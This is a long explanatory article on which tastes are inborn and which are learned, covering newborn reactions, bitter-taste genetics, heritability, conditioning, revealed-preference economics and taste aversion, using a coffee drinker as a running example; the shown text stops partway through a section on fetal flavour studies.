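# Inborn and Learned Tastes, and What Choices Reveal About Values

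## What do taste, preference and value mean?

People are born liking some tastes and disliking others, and experience then changes many of these reactions. Babies reject bitterness without being taught to, yet many adults seem to enjoy black coffee and beer. Psychologists and geneticists study how that change happens. Economists have spent most of a century studying what people's purchases can show about their preferences. Both lines of work bear on the older question of how far people's choices show what they care about, which researchers now also ask about AI systems.

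The word "taste" has two meanings. In the narrow sense, it covers what the tongue senses: sweet, salty, sour, bitter and savoury. Flavour combines taste with smell and texture. In economics, a taste is a standing preference of any kind, such as for coffee or short commutes.

### One drinker and one cup

Imagine a woman who tried black coffee at nineteen and hated how bitter it was. Now thirty-five, she stops every morning at a counter that sells black coffee and hot chocolate at the same price, and she buys the coffee. Her habit involves sensing, liking, wanting, preferring, choosing and valuing, and people often use one of these words when they mean another.

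She senses the coffee when receptors on her tongue detect its bitter compounds. Humans have about 26 working genes for such receptors, according to *Phenome-wide investigation of dietary and health outcomes associated with bitter taste receptor*, and variation in those genes makes the same substance taste more bitter to some people than to others. People who taste a bitter compound more strongly don't always avoid drinks that contain it. *Understanding the role of bitter taste perception in coffee, tea and alcohol* applied Mendelian randomisation, a method that treats inherited genetic variants as a natural experiment, to up to 438,870 participants in the UK Biobank health study. People whose genes predicted that caffeine would taste more bitter drank more coffee, by about 0.15 cups a day for each standard deviation of predicted bitterness. For quinine, which is also bitter, the same increase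 in predicted bitterness went with about 0.08 fewer cups of coffee a day. So knowing exactly how bitter the coffee tastes to her is not enough to predict whether she will drink it.

Liking is the pleasure the coffee gives her while she drinks it, and wanting is the motivation that gets her to the counter. In ordinary life they mostly rise and fall together, and it took laboratory work to separate them, as *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do, so researchers can measure liking without making the animal fetch anything. When experimenters removed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, from two regions of rats' brains, the rats never again ate or drank of their own accord. They still licked their lips as usual when someone put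 a sweet solution in their mouths. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, likewise gave normal ratings of how much they liked sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about such things.

Researchers disagree about whether wanting and liking are separate in the brain. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory that a single specification of something as a reward produces both the effort to get it and the feeling on getting it, so the split between wanting and liking is only apparent. Whether or not the theory is right, the distinction still describes behaviour. A rat that enjoys sugar but will not cross the cage for it likes the sugar without wanting it.

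A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Our drinker may like both drinks, or neither, and still rank coffee above hot chocolate. Preferences also change less from moment to moment than wants do. *Coffee but not caffeine consumption reduces the reward value of coffee* (2020) reports that drinking a cup of coffee makes coffee less appealing afterwards, much as people tire of a food they have just eaten. Our drinker can turn down a second cup and still prefer coffee to hot chocolate in general.

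Choosing is an event, such as when she points at the coffee and pays. A choice usually follows a preference, but it can go against one, as when she buys hot chocolate because her doctor has told her to cut down on caffeine. In *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, Kowalczyk and Tworowska (2026) warn against treating appetite, liking for sweetness and food choice as interchangeable, since different mechanisms may cause them.

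Of the three, a value applies most widely, because it is something she cares about and would act on across different situations. Suppose she is a nurse who cares about being alert with her patients. She would then take a nap or a caffeine tablet if either worked better, and she might skip coffee on holiday. If she cares instead about having ten quiet minutes to herself before starting on the ward, a tablet would be useless to her, but herbal tea might do. She ranks the two drinks at the counter the same way in both cases, so her ranking is only evidence of what she values.

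### Four meanings of "fixed by biology"

Roughly speaking, her dislike of the first cup comes from biology and her present habit comes from experience. But saying that biology has fixed a taste may mean that it is present at birth, that all people share it, that it is heritable, or that nothing can change it. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the other three.

Heritability needs a definition, because it sounds like a fact about one person and is a fact about a population. In its broad form it is a ratio:

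heritability = variation in the trait due to genetic differences ÷ total variation in the trait

Heritability equals 1 if genetic differences account for all the variation in a trait within a group, and 0 if they account for none. Mameli and Bateson (2006) point out in *Innateness and the sciences* that if everyone in a population has two legs except those who lost one in an accident, the heritability of having two legs is zero. Genes help to build legs, but they do not explain why some people in that population have fewer than two.

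Much of what separates the four claims comes from Mameli and Bateson's examples:

- Present at birth. Animals learn before they are born. Mallard ducklings get better at recognising the adult call of their species by hearing the calls they themselves make inside the egg. A human baby can likewise arrive with something it picked up in the womb, and since wombs differ, other babies may lack it, with no genetic difference behind the gap and nothing to stop later experience undoing it.
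- Shared by all. Children everywhere come to believe that water is a liquid. No one has the belief at birth, genetic differences do not explain who holds it, and a child who grew up without liquid water would not form it.
- Heritable. Some people cannot taste PTC and PROP, two test compounds that others find extremely bitter. About a third of the population are non-tasters, so the sensitivity is far from universal, but it is strongly heritable: *Perceived Bitterness of Antidesma bunius Berries Is Inversely Related to hTAS2R38-PAV Diplotype* puts the figure at 0.84 for PTC and 0.80 for PROP.
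- Unchangeable. Many food preferences are easy to shape while they are forming and hard to shift afterwards. That makes them stubborn without making them inborn, universal or heritable.

A heritable trait can still be learned, as a liking for coffee seems to be, unlike the ability to taste PTC. Cornelis and van Dam (2021), in *Genetic determinants of liking and intake of coffee and other bitter foods*, compared the genes of British and American adults with what they liked and drank. They expected genes for bitter taste to matter most among people who take their coffee black. But preferences about how coffee tastes were more closely associated with genes for caffeine sensitivity, and Cornelis and van Dam suggest that conditioning may be the reason. If they are right, people learn to like coffee by drinking it, even though the differences between drinkers are partly genetic.

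Scientists also mix these claims up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) gives Bateson's list of six meanings that researchers attach to "innate", which includes versions of the four above, "adapted by evolution" and "not learned". It also describes his complaint that researchers show a trait is present at birth and then infer, without further evidence, that the environment cannot affect it. Ordinary people make similar inferences. In *Innateness is for animals*, Nettle told 200 British adults about a person or an animal with some ability, such as finding wild fruit, and asked whether the ability was innate, whether it was in the genes and whether it was biological. Participants had seen no evidence that the ability was fixed or typical of the group, but each additional "yes" multiplied the odds that they would call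 it fixed by about 1.7, and the odds that they would call it typical by nearly two.

"Inborn" is a safer word if it means only that a reaction is unlearned. An inborn dislike of bitterness could then vary between people, and it could also fade. *Development of food preferences* (1999), a review of how children come to eat what they eat, includes among inborn traits the unlearned reactions to the basic tastes, a wariness of new foods, and a readiness to learn preferences from the settings in which people eat foods and from what happens afterwards. On that account, our drinker's ability to learn to like coffee is as inborn as her initial dislike.

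### Two ways of learning

Conditioning is learning in which a stimulus or an action gains or loses value because of what accompanies or follows it. It has two basic forms.

In Pavlovian conditioning, two stimuli occur together until one takes on some of the significance of the other. *Animal Models of Alcohol's Motivational Effects* describes the usual procedure with tastes. Experimenters give a rat a food or liquid with an unfamiliar taste, the conditioned stimulus, and pair it with a drug, most often by injection. The drug's effect is the unconditioned stimulus because the animal responds to it without training. Later, they offer the taste without the drug and measure how much the rat takes. Pairing can raise or lower the value of a taste. Rats and mice, for example, learn to avoid a taste that has been paired with a moderate or high dose of alcohol. Pairing can also change liking itself.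 Robinson and Berridge describe dopamine-depleted rats that licked their lips at a sweet taste before aversion training and gaped at it afterward.

People similarly learn to like drinks that contain caffeine. *Why Do You Drink Caffeine?* summarises earlier experiments in which people liked a new drink more after a few exposures if it contained caffeine and they were in caffeine withdrawal. A randomised trial, *Caffeine increases sugar-sweetened beverage consumption in a free-living population*, used a lemon drink with so little caffeine that trained tasters could not tell it from the plain version. Participants liked the caffeinated drink more and drank more of it. Because the two versions tasted the same, the difference had to come from the caffeine's effects after swallowing.

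In instrumental conditioning, an action becomes more likely if something good follows it or if it ends something unpleasant, such as a withdrawal headache. This can happen without the person noticing. Robinson and Berridge recount an experiment in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons, one for a salt solution and one for cocaine at a dose too low to feel. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

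Both kinds of learning can happen when she buys coffee, because the lift from the caffeine follows both the flavour and the act of buying the cup. If pairing the flavour with caffeine has made her like the flavour more, she should also enjoy decaffeinated coffee, at least for a while. If she has only learned that buying coffee gets her through the morning, she may still dislike the taste.

### From choices to preferences

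In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of the consumer that began with purchases. Economists had long explained demand by utility, which they thought of as a quantity of satisfaction, though nobody could measure it. Samuelson complained that even the theories that claimed to have given up the idea showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He looked instead at what a buyer took and what else the same money would have bought. If our drinker could have had hot chocolate but took coffee, she has revealed that she prefers coffee. Wong, in *New theory*, quotes Samuelson's remark that three postulates could support the whole theory of consumer behaviour.

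It is easy to take Samuelson for a behaviourist who wanted utility out of economics altogether. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that this is a misreading, and that from about the middle of 1938 Samuelson favoured a version of utility that records order and nothing else. That is still the usual version. A utility function *u* assigns a number to each option so that

*u*(coffee) > *u*(hot chocolate) exactly when she prefers coffee to hot chocolate.

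For a limited menu, such a function exists as long as she can compare every pair of options and her rankings never form a cycle. Only the order of the numbers matters. Three and one represent her ranking as well as 300 and 299, so the numbers don't show how much more she enjoys the coffee, or whether she enjoys it at all. A utility function summarises her ranking and doesn't imply that she calculates anything or has even heard of utility.

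The less an observer knows about the alternatives, the less they can infer from a single purchase. If the hot chocolate machine was broken that day, the purchase is no evidence of what the buyer thinks of hot chocolate. With a long run of purchases, the observer must also ask whether a single ranking could explain them all. Economists test this formally with the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

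One could also ask her what she prefers. Her answer would be a stated preference, which she can give without having to live with the option she names. People get such reports wrong, as the cocaine users did about their own button-pressing. But purchases can be misleading too, for instance if she bought the cup for a colleague, and asking can reveal things that her purchases don't, such as what she thought of coffee at nineteen.

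### What an observer of the mornings could know

Suppose a man at the next table sees her every morning and knows nothing else about her. After six months he can say that she chooses coffee over hot chocolate when both are available at the same price. He can write down a utility function that gives coffee the higher number and predict with some confidence what she will buy tomorrow. This is probably enough for the owner of the counter, who has to order the beans.

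The observer could not tell why she drinks coffee. She may have come to love the flavour. She may dislike it as much as ever but want the caffeine, or want to prevent a headache. Or she may like the quiet ten minutes, and have ordered coffee once and never thought about it again. He would see the same behaviour in each case. He would also see it if she had loved coffee from her first sip, so he could not even tell whether she had ever disliked it.

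He could only partly fill the gap from research on other heavy coffee drinkers, because the findings conflict. Koranyi, Brückner and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociation between wanting and liking for coffee in heavy drinkers*, gave 24 heavy drinkers and 32 people who drank little or no coffee two timed sorting tasks, one designed to measure wanting and the other liking. The heavy drinkers wanted coffee more than the other group did, but didn't like it more. Koranyi and colleagues conclude that repeated use makes wanting independent of liking. A comparison between two groups cannot establish that, because people who wanted coffee strongly from the start may be the ones who became heavy drinkers. The British Psychological Society noted that this kind of task has been criticized in other research, and Daily Coffee News' *Want vs like research applies addiction theory to coffee drinkers* (2020)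 mentions a 2017 study that found no such split between wanting and liking.

A newer experiment at the University of Sussex, *Effects of Habitual Caffeine Consumption and Deprivation on Wanting and Liking*, compared 32 people who drank at least two cups a day with 32 who drank less than one. When the researchers asked directly, wanting exceeded liking by more among the heavy drinkers. On the timed task, wanting exceeded liking in both groups, which counts somewhat against the idea that heavy use creates the gap. Going without caffeine didn't change these results, so relief from withdrawal probably isn't the full explanation. The findings give some reason to suspect that a heavy drinker wants the drink more than she enjoys it, but not enough to conclude this about the woman at the counter.

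The observer would learn more by changing the coffee drinker's options. With her agreement, the staff at the counter could serve her decaffeinated coffee on some mornings and ordinary coffee on others without saying which. If she has come to love the flavour, she should enjoy both, at least at first. If she has been tolerating the bitterness to get the caffeine, she should lose interest in the decaffeinated coffee once she notices that it has no effect on her. If she only wanted ten minutes to herself, she may never notice the difference.

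## Which tastes are people born with?

Newborns accept sweet tastes and reject bitter ones before their first feed. They also seem to dislike sourness and like savoury soup, while salt has little effect on them for the first few months. Most of the evidence comes from watching babies' faces and measuring how much they drink, and these two methods sometimes give different results.

### Faces in the first hours

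Jacob Steiner, of the Hebrew University's dental school in Jerusalem, noticed that people made much the same faces at sweet, sour and bitter solutions whatever their age, sex or culture. He suspected that the expressions were innate. He then tested babies 3 to 10 hours after birth, before their first feeding, and found that they made the same faces as the adults (Steiner, 1997, *Taste-acceptance and taste-aversion reflected by behavioral manifestations in man and animals*).

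*The Relationship Between Infant Facial Expressions and Food Acceptance* (Forestell and Mennella, 2017) describes how Steiner put a half-millilitre drop of solution on the baby's tongue. The sweet solution contained about 250 grams of sugar per litre, more than twice as much as cola, and babies responded to it by relaxing their faces, sucking and smiling. They squinted and pursed their lips at citric acid, and gaped at a weak solution of quinine, the bitter ingredient in tonic water.

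Steiner's early reports described whole expressions, such as "smiling", which leaves room for observers to see what they expect. In 1988 Diana Rosenstein and Harriet Oster tested babies within hours of birth using a stricter method, a coding system Oster had adapted for infants that records each visible facial movement separately. They used the same concentrations as Steiner and also saw pursed lips for sour and gaping for bitter. When given the sweet solution, the babies briefly wrinkled their noses or raised their cheeks, then relaxed and sucked, but the researchers saw no smiles. The smile is therefore doubtful, but the differences between the responses to sweet, sour and bitter held up under closer measurement.

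In two other experiments, the coders did not know which solution a baby had tasted. In *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities*, a study of 23 newborns, stronger solutions produced the typical movements more often. In *A method for the assessment of facial hedonic reactions in newborns*, two trained researchers scored videos of 100 babies about 15 hours old and counted more positive expressions after sugar than after a neutral solution.

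Steiner also tested newborns with anencephaly or hydranencephaly, conditions that leave a baby without most of the forebrain. These babies had not fed either, and they made the same faces. Steiner concluded that the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord, controls the reactions without the cortex. He can't have tested many such babies, but Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren soon found similar reactions in rats whose forebrains had been disconnected from their brainstems.

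### Five tastes in the first year

Schwartz, Issanchou and Nicklaus (2009), in *Developmental changes in the acceptance of the five basic tastes*, followed up these findings in older babies. They tested 45 infants at three months, 45 at six months and 45 at twelve months. For each taste, a baby got four bottles for 45 seconds each: water, the taste, the taste again, and water. The solutions were only moderately strong, about as intense as the sweetness of breast milk. Schwartz and her colleagues weighed the bottles and calculated

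intake ratio = taste solution drunk ÷ (taste solution drunk + water drunk)

A ratio of 0.5 means that the baby drank equal amounts of each, and a higher ratio means that it drank more of the taste. An experimenter who did not know what was in the bottle also rated how much the baby seemed to like it, and the ratings gave a second ratio on the same scale. The averages at three, six and twelve months were:

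| Taste | Intake ratio | Liking ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 0.56, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.56, 0.58, 0.53 |
| Savoury | 0.49, 0.52, 0.49 | 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 |
| Sour | 0.47, 0.51, 0.47 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.43 |
| Bitter | 0.48, 0.47, 0.46 | 0.43, 0.46, 0.45 |
| Salty | 0.49, 0.57, 0.61 | 0.50, 0.53, 0.59 |

The evidence for an inborn liking is clearest for sweetness. Newborns drink more sugar solution than water. Sugar also dulls pain, and *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* reports that a 24 per cent solution works well enough for clinicians to give it to babies during immunisations. The usual evolutionary explanation is that sweet foods supply energy and that breast milk is sweet. Liem and Russell (2019), in *The Influence of Taste Liking*, add that children in many countries prefer stronger sweetness than adults do, perhaps because growing bodies need the energy. One study followed the same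 people from ages 11 to 15 until ages 19 to 25 and found that their preference for sweetness fell.

Savoury taste comes largely from glutamate, and a liking for it may help steer people towards protein. But babies' reactions to glutamate depend on what it is mixed into. Newborns respond to soup with added monosodium glutamate much as they do to sugar, whereas infants in other experiments rejected monosodium glutamate in plain water. The babies Schwartz and colleagues tested in Dijon were indifferent to it in water. If the liking is inborn, it seems to need other flavours too.

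Sourness makes newborns purse their lips, and they drink less of a weak sugar solution when citric acid is added. They don't drink less water when the acid is added, though, and Liem and Russell note that acid also makes sugar taste less sweet. A common suggestion is that sourness is a warning sign of unripe or spoiled food. But Schwartz and colleagues cite findings that 23 per cent of toddlers aged 15 to 20 months and 35 per cent of children aged five to nine preferred very sour samples.

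Bitter food is often poisonous, so an animal that spits it out has a better chance of surviving. Newborns gape at bitter tastes, yet they drink a sugar solution just as readily when it contains urea, a bitter compound. Forestell and Mennella report that babies start to drink less of the mixture at about two weeks. The babies in Dijon seemed to dislike urea at all three ages but drank significantly less of it than of water only at six months. Babies seem able to gape at a bitter taste before they can reliably control how much they swallow.

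Children's response to salt develops differently. Rosenstein and Oster gave newborns a solution saltier than seawater and saw only vague movements of the mouth and lips, with an occasional frown or wrinkled nose. *Infants’ and Children’s Salt Taste Perception and Liking* mentions a study in which newborns sucked milder salt water in less frequent bursts, so it may bother some babies. Babies begin to prefer salty water at about four to six months. By about age three, children reject salty water but still like salt in foods where they expect it.

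Perhaps the cells or nerves that detect salt mature after birth, as they do in some animals. The preference would then be inborn in the sense of unlearned, though absent at birth. Or babies may learn to like salt from their first solid foods. The Dijon results cannot settle this, because only 4 per cent of the three-month-olds were eating solids, compared with 80 per cent of the six-month-olds. Liem and Russell favour maturation, arguing that the preference appears without earlier exposure to salty food.

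The babies also varied a good deal around the averages. At three months, 47 per cent drank more of the bitter solution than of water, and 31 per cent drank less of the sweet solution than of water. Some of this variation must be chance, since a baby offered two identical bottles would rarely drink the same amount from each. But for most tastes the differences between babies grew over the year, which chance alone would not explain.

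### From the tongue to the face

Taste buds contain separate types of cell for sweet, sour, bitter, salty and savoury tastes, according to *The receptors and cells for mammalian taste* (2006). Receptors on the surface of each cell bind particular molecules and make the cell signal to a nerve. A bitter cell carries many kinds of bitter receptor, so very different substances set off the same cell. Charles Zuker, whose team helped discover these receptors, argues in *Taste Perception* that this makes sense because an animal needs to know that something is bitter, but not exactly what it is.

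The signal travels along the nerve to the brainstem, where it can take two routes. One leads to circuits there that control the muscles of the jaw, tongue and throat and produce sucking and swallowing, or spitting, as Hübner, Töle and Meyerhof (2013) describe in *Development of Taste Preferences and Aversions*. Babies without a forebrain still have this route. The other goes up through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to the taste cortex and then to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes.

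Since the first route is enough to produce the expressions, a relaxed face doesn't prove that a baby feels pleasure. Steiner said that nobody can measure feelings directly, and he thought it more accurate to describe tastes as "acceptable" or "to be avoided" than as pleasant or unpleasant. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* separates a basic "liking" reaction, which may be unconscious, from the liking a person feels.

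*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* (Rolls, 2021) gives a reason to take this distinction seriously. Rolls and his colleagues let macaques drink glucose until they wanted no more. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that had responded to the taste of glucose stopped responding, while neurons in the taste cortex continued to respond. Rolls concludes that in primates the earlier stages of taste processing register what a taste is and how strong it is, and only the orbitofrontal cortex represents how pleasant it is. If he is right, the babies without a forebrain looked pleased without feeling any pleasure.

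In people with intact brains, facial expressions do give some information about feelings. When Steiner asked healthy adults to rate tastes and smells, their ratings correlated with how pleased they looked to two judges who scored the faces blind. Patients with depression, however, showed much weaker facial reactions to sweetness, though they could still rate it adequately. *Measuring anhedonia* explains that the method works better with infants and rodents because adults can hide or fake a grimace. Forestell and Mennella also note that a baby may screw up its face at a lemon while sucking it eagerly.

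People can also prefer a taste without being able to identify it. Hübner and colleagues describe a man with extensive forebrain damage and a memory of about 45 seconds. He called every solution "pop", but when offered a salty and a sweet one together, he vehemently asked for the sweet one. A newborn's reaction to sugar may likewise need very little understanding of what sugar is.

### Moving a bitter receptor

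In 2005 Zuker's team reported a test of whether attraction depends on the molecule or on the cell that detects it. Mice are largely indifferent to a family of compounds called beta-glucopyranosides, which taste strongly bitter to people. The researchers put the human receptor for these compounds into the bitter-sensing cells of some mice, and those mice avoided the compounds. They put the same receptor into the sweet-sensing cells of other mice, which were then strongly attracted to the compounds.

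The team got a similar result with a synthetic drug that mice normally can't taste. Mice with a receptor for the drug in their sweet cells sought it out, and mice with the receptor in their bitter cells avoided it. In both experiments, the type of cell determined whether the mouse approached or withdrew, as would be expected if nerves from sweet cells triggered approach and nerves from bitter cells triggered avoidance.

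The mice had used their sweet cells all their lives, starting with their mothers' milk, so they might have learned that a signal from those cells means food. The team addressed this possibility for bitterness in another part of the study. They bred mice that lacked a protein their taste cells needed to signal bitterness, then waited until adulthood to switch the protein on in their bitter cells. In brief tests that counted licks, these mice rejected bitter compounds just as ordinary mice do. They had grown up without tasting anything bitter, so they could hardly have learned to avoid it.

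The study included no such test for sweetness, so the case that attraction to sweetness is also unlearned relies more on the human newborns, who accepted sugar before they had ever had milk.

### Why people differ

The best-studied difference between people involves TAS2R38, the gene for one of the bitter receptors. Its two common versions produce proteins that differ at three positions. One protein responds strongly to the test compounds PTC and PROP and the other hardly responds, which is the main reason some people are non-tasters. Zuker's team confirmed the receptor's role by giving the human receptor to mice, which normally cannot taste PTC. The mice then avoided PTC at concentrations close to those people can detect.

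Related compounds occur in broccoli and other vegetables in the cabbage family. *Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited* reports that "supertasters", who are unusually sensitive to bitterness, like these vegetables less. The gene would help less to explain our drinker's first black coffee, because caffeine acts on other bitter receptors.

To estimate how far genes account for differences in liking a food, researchers often compare twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, a rough estimate is

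heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Suppose ratings of broccoli correlate at 0.70 in identical twins and 0.45 in fraternal twins. Heritability is then about 0.50. Another 0.20 of the variation comes from the environment that twins share, such as family meals, and the remaining 0.30 from experiences that only one twin had and from measurement error.

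Estimates of genetic influence vary with the food and with age. *Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited* describes heritable differences in wariness of new foods and in the rejection of meat, fish, fruit and vegetables, but not of smooth, fatty foods such as yoghurt. Texture may explain some of this pattern, so it is not evidence about taste alone. Liem and Russell report that genetic effects on how much people like and eat vegetables seem to weaken from childhood into adulthood. They also cite twin research in which the shared home mattered in early childhood, but individual experience mattered more by young adulthood.

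Genome-wide studies look for the genetic variants behind such differences by comparing the DNA of many people who do and don't like a food. The variants they find may have nothing to do with the tongue. For example, Cornelis and van Dam linked coffee preferences to caffeine-sensitivity genes.

A heritability figure doesn't measure how hard a liking is to change. Three groups of people with different genes might rate broccoli at 3, 5 and 7 out of 10. If better cooking raised the ratings to 5, 7 and 9, everyone would like broccoli more, but the differences between the groups would stay the same, and so would the heritability. If a country fed all its children identical lunches, their experience of food would differ less and heritability would rise, even though no child's tastes had become harder to change.

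An inborn reaction can also have low heritability, as having two legs does. In *Taste elicited activity in facial muscle regions*, researchers recorded facial muscle activity in infants aged five to eight weeks. Almost all of them reacted to quinine, which leaves little variation for genetic differences to explain.

### Tasting in the womb

Steiner's newborns had never fed, but they had tasted amniotic fluid in the womb. Taste buds begin to form about eight weeks after conception, and the fetus starts to swallow the fluid at around twelve weeks. *Sensors that Learn* reports that facial reflexes to taste, especially bitter taste, first appear in weeks 26 to 28, and that the fetus later swallows faster or slower depending on how sweet or bitter the fluid is. The newborns' reactions might therefore be learned.

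Animals can form taste memories before birth. In *Detection of novelty by perinatal rats* (2000), researchers exposed rat fetuses to the sweetener saccharin on day 19 of gestation. Two days later, the fetuses responded to it differently from fetuses that had never encountered it. Fetuses exposed on day 17 or 18 showed no memory of it, so this kind of learning begins only shortly before birth.

In humans, learning in the womb could explain some of the milder and more variable reactions. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that urea in amniotic fluid may make young babies more tolerant of its taste. Forestell and Mennella describe how infants whose mothers had become dehydrated from morning sickness made fewer negative faces at salt than other infants did. Glutamate in the fluid might help make savoury soup acceptable to babies, who can also become familiar with flavours from their mothers' diets,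 such as garlic or carrot.

Familiarity doesn't explain newborns' reactions to sweet and bitter well. Amniotic fluid contains salt and urea as well as sugar, so if exposure were enough to make newborns like a taste, they should like all three. The strangeness of quinine doesn't explain why they gape at it either, because strong citric acid is also new to them and they purse their lips at that instead. The mice that first tasted bitterness as adults also rejected it.

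*Are There Sensitive Periods for Food Acceptance in Infancy?* treats only the liking for sweetness and the rejection of bitterness as inborn, and all other taste preferences as learned. That is probably a little too strict, because newborns react to sourness with a distinct facial expression before their first feed, and there is no obvious way they could have learned it in the womb. For savoury and salty tastes, though, the evidence makes a role for learning more plausible.

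## How does experience form tastes, and how far can it change inborn ones?

A newborn's reactions to sweetness and bitterness would be little help in choosing between lentils, bread and cheese. Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning of food preferences*, argue that people and other omnivores are born with a few such preferences and have to learn the rest from the flavours of foods and from what happens after they swallow them. Most of this learning concerns particular foods. It is less clear whether experience can also change how much a person likes sweetness or saltiness in general, and studies of sugar and salt have given different answers.

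### Twelve servings of beans

The simplest way to learn to like a food is to keep eating it. Combining it with a flavour the person already likes may also help, as when people start drinking coffee with plenty of sugar and gradually leave it out. People may also come to like a food because of its calories, which the gut detects only after they swallow.

Jakobsen, Byrne and Andersen (2026), in *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies*, tested all three methods on 70 Danish adults who were unfamiliar with fava beans. Each person was to eat 12 servings at home over three weeks. Some ate the beans plain. Others added a teaspoon of barbecue spice, which they had all said beforehand they liked a lot. The rest fried the beans in a tablespoon of rapeseed oil, which added about 500 kilojoules (120 calories). Everyone tasted plain beans before and after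 the three weeks and rated them from 1 to 9.

| Beans eaten at home | People | Liking before | Change in liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22 | 5.09 | +1.32 |
| With barbecue spice | 25 | 5.12 | −0.24 |
| With oil | 23 | 5.04 | −0.22 |

Only the people who had eaten plain beans came to like them more, and they also wanted to eat them more. But the other groups had eaten the beans 12 times too, so familiarity with fava beans can't have been enough. Perhaps people got used to the exact dish they had been eating. At the final tasting, the plain-bean group had the same dish again, while the others had theirs without the spice or oil. Dropouts may also have affected the result. Five people left the plain-bean group and nobody left the others, and someone who can't stand plain beans has a good reason to leave.

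What the plain-bean group learned seems to have applied only to fava beans, since their liking for butter beans, which are about the same size and density, hardly changed. Learning to like coffee could be just as narrow, so the woman at the counter might enjoy her black coffee and still dislike tonic water.

Pairing a flavour with calories creates a preference much more reliably in animals. In a typical experiment, a rat drinks water with one flavour while a tube delivers sugar to its stomach. On other days it drinks a different flavour while the tube delivers only water. The rat later prefers the flavour that came with the sugar, although the sugar never touched its tongue. Stomach stretching can't explain this preference, because plain water stretches the stomach too. Berthoud and colleagues report that a protein called SGLT1, which carries glucose through the wall of the intestine, is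 important for this kind of learning.

The Danish experiment may have failed to reproduce this effect because a spoonful of oil is too little to notice. People could also eat other things before and after the beans, which would have made it hard to connect the extra calories with the beans. Jakobsen and colleagues note that research on pairing foods with liked flavours has failed about as often as it has succeeded. So if our drinker took sugar in her coffee at first, the sugar may or may not have helped her to like the flavour.

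### Aversion after illness

A single bout of sickness can put an animal off a flavour. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, found that this kind of learning is selective. They let rats drink saccharin-sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when the rats licked it. Some rats then received electric shocks to the feet, and others became ill from X-rays or lithium. Later, the experimenters tested the sweet taste separately from the light and noise.

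The rats that had received shocks avoided the bright, noisy water but not the sweet water, while those that had been ill avoided only the sweet water. The rats learned readily about some combinations of cue and punishment and barely at all about others. Weak cues or mild punishments can't explain this, since each cue put off one group and each punishment made the rats avoid one kind of water.

Many psychologists at the time assumed that an animal could learn to connect any cue it noticed with any consequence. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers complaining of too many treatments and others of too few. He and his colleagues then repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets as cues. The rats learned to avoid pellets of a particular size after shock and pellets with a particular taste after illness.

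The original experiment did not rule out the possibility that illness makes rats wary of any flavour, and shock makes them wary of any noise, without the rats connecting one event with the other. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* reports that the 1966 study lacked important controls and describes later research that dealt with the problem. The effect has held up, and it is a sensible bias for an animal to have, because something it ate is far more likely to cause nausea than something it heard.

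Sickness from food often begins long after the taste has gone. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) investigated how the brain connects the taste with the later sickness. They gave grape Kool-Aid to mice, some of which had already drunk it over the previous four days. Thirty minutes later, they injected the mice with lithium chloride to make them feel sick. When offered the drink again two days later, the mice that had found it new avoided it, while those that already knew it still preferred it to water.

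The researchers then recorded from cells in the central amygdala, a region deep in the brain involved in learning about threats. The new flavour activated 34 per cent of these cells, compared with 11 per cent for water. The cells quietened once the mice stopped drinking, so continued firing in these cells does not explain how the brain links the flavour to the later sickness. The sickness signal then reactivated the cells that had responded to the flavour. Those it reactivated most strongly also responded more to the flavour when the mice tasted it again days later. When the researchers destroyed the brainstem cells that carry the sickness signal, this selective reactivation disappeared and the mice learned less well.

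Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, found that brainstem cells of the same type also play a part earlier, during the meal. About 23 per cent of the cells responded while mice drank a liquid food and 43 per cent responded to lithium, but only 4 per cent responded to both. In another experiment, the researchers silenced the cells only while mice drank a new sweetener, and this stopped the mice from learning to avoid it when lithium later made them sick.

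People also develop aversions after food poisoning, although nobody has observed individual cells doing this in a human amygdala. If familiarity with a flavour protects people from aversions, as it does mice, sickness would have been most likely to put our drinker off coffee at nineteen. After sixteen years of harmless cups, she could probably catch a stomach bug after breakfast and drink coffee again the following week.

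### Flavours before birth

In *Flavor Sensing in Utero and Emerging Discriminative Behaviors in the Human Fetus* (2022), Ustun, Reissland and colleagues looked for immediate reactions in fetuses to flavours from their mothers' food. At 32 weeks of pregnancy and again at 36, they gave women a capsule of powdered carrot or kale and scanned the fetuses with ultrasound about 20 minutes later. Coders who did not know what each woman had swallowed classified the fetuses' facial movements frame by frame. Some combinations look like laughing to an adult, and others like crying.

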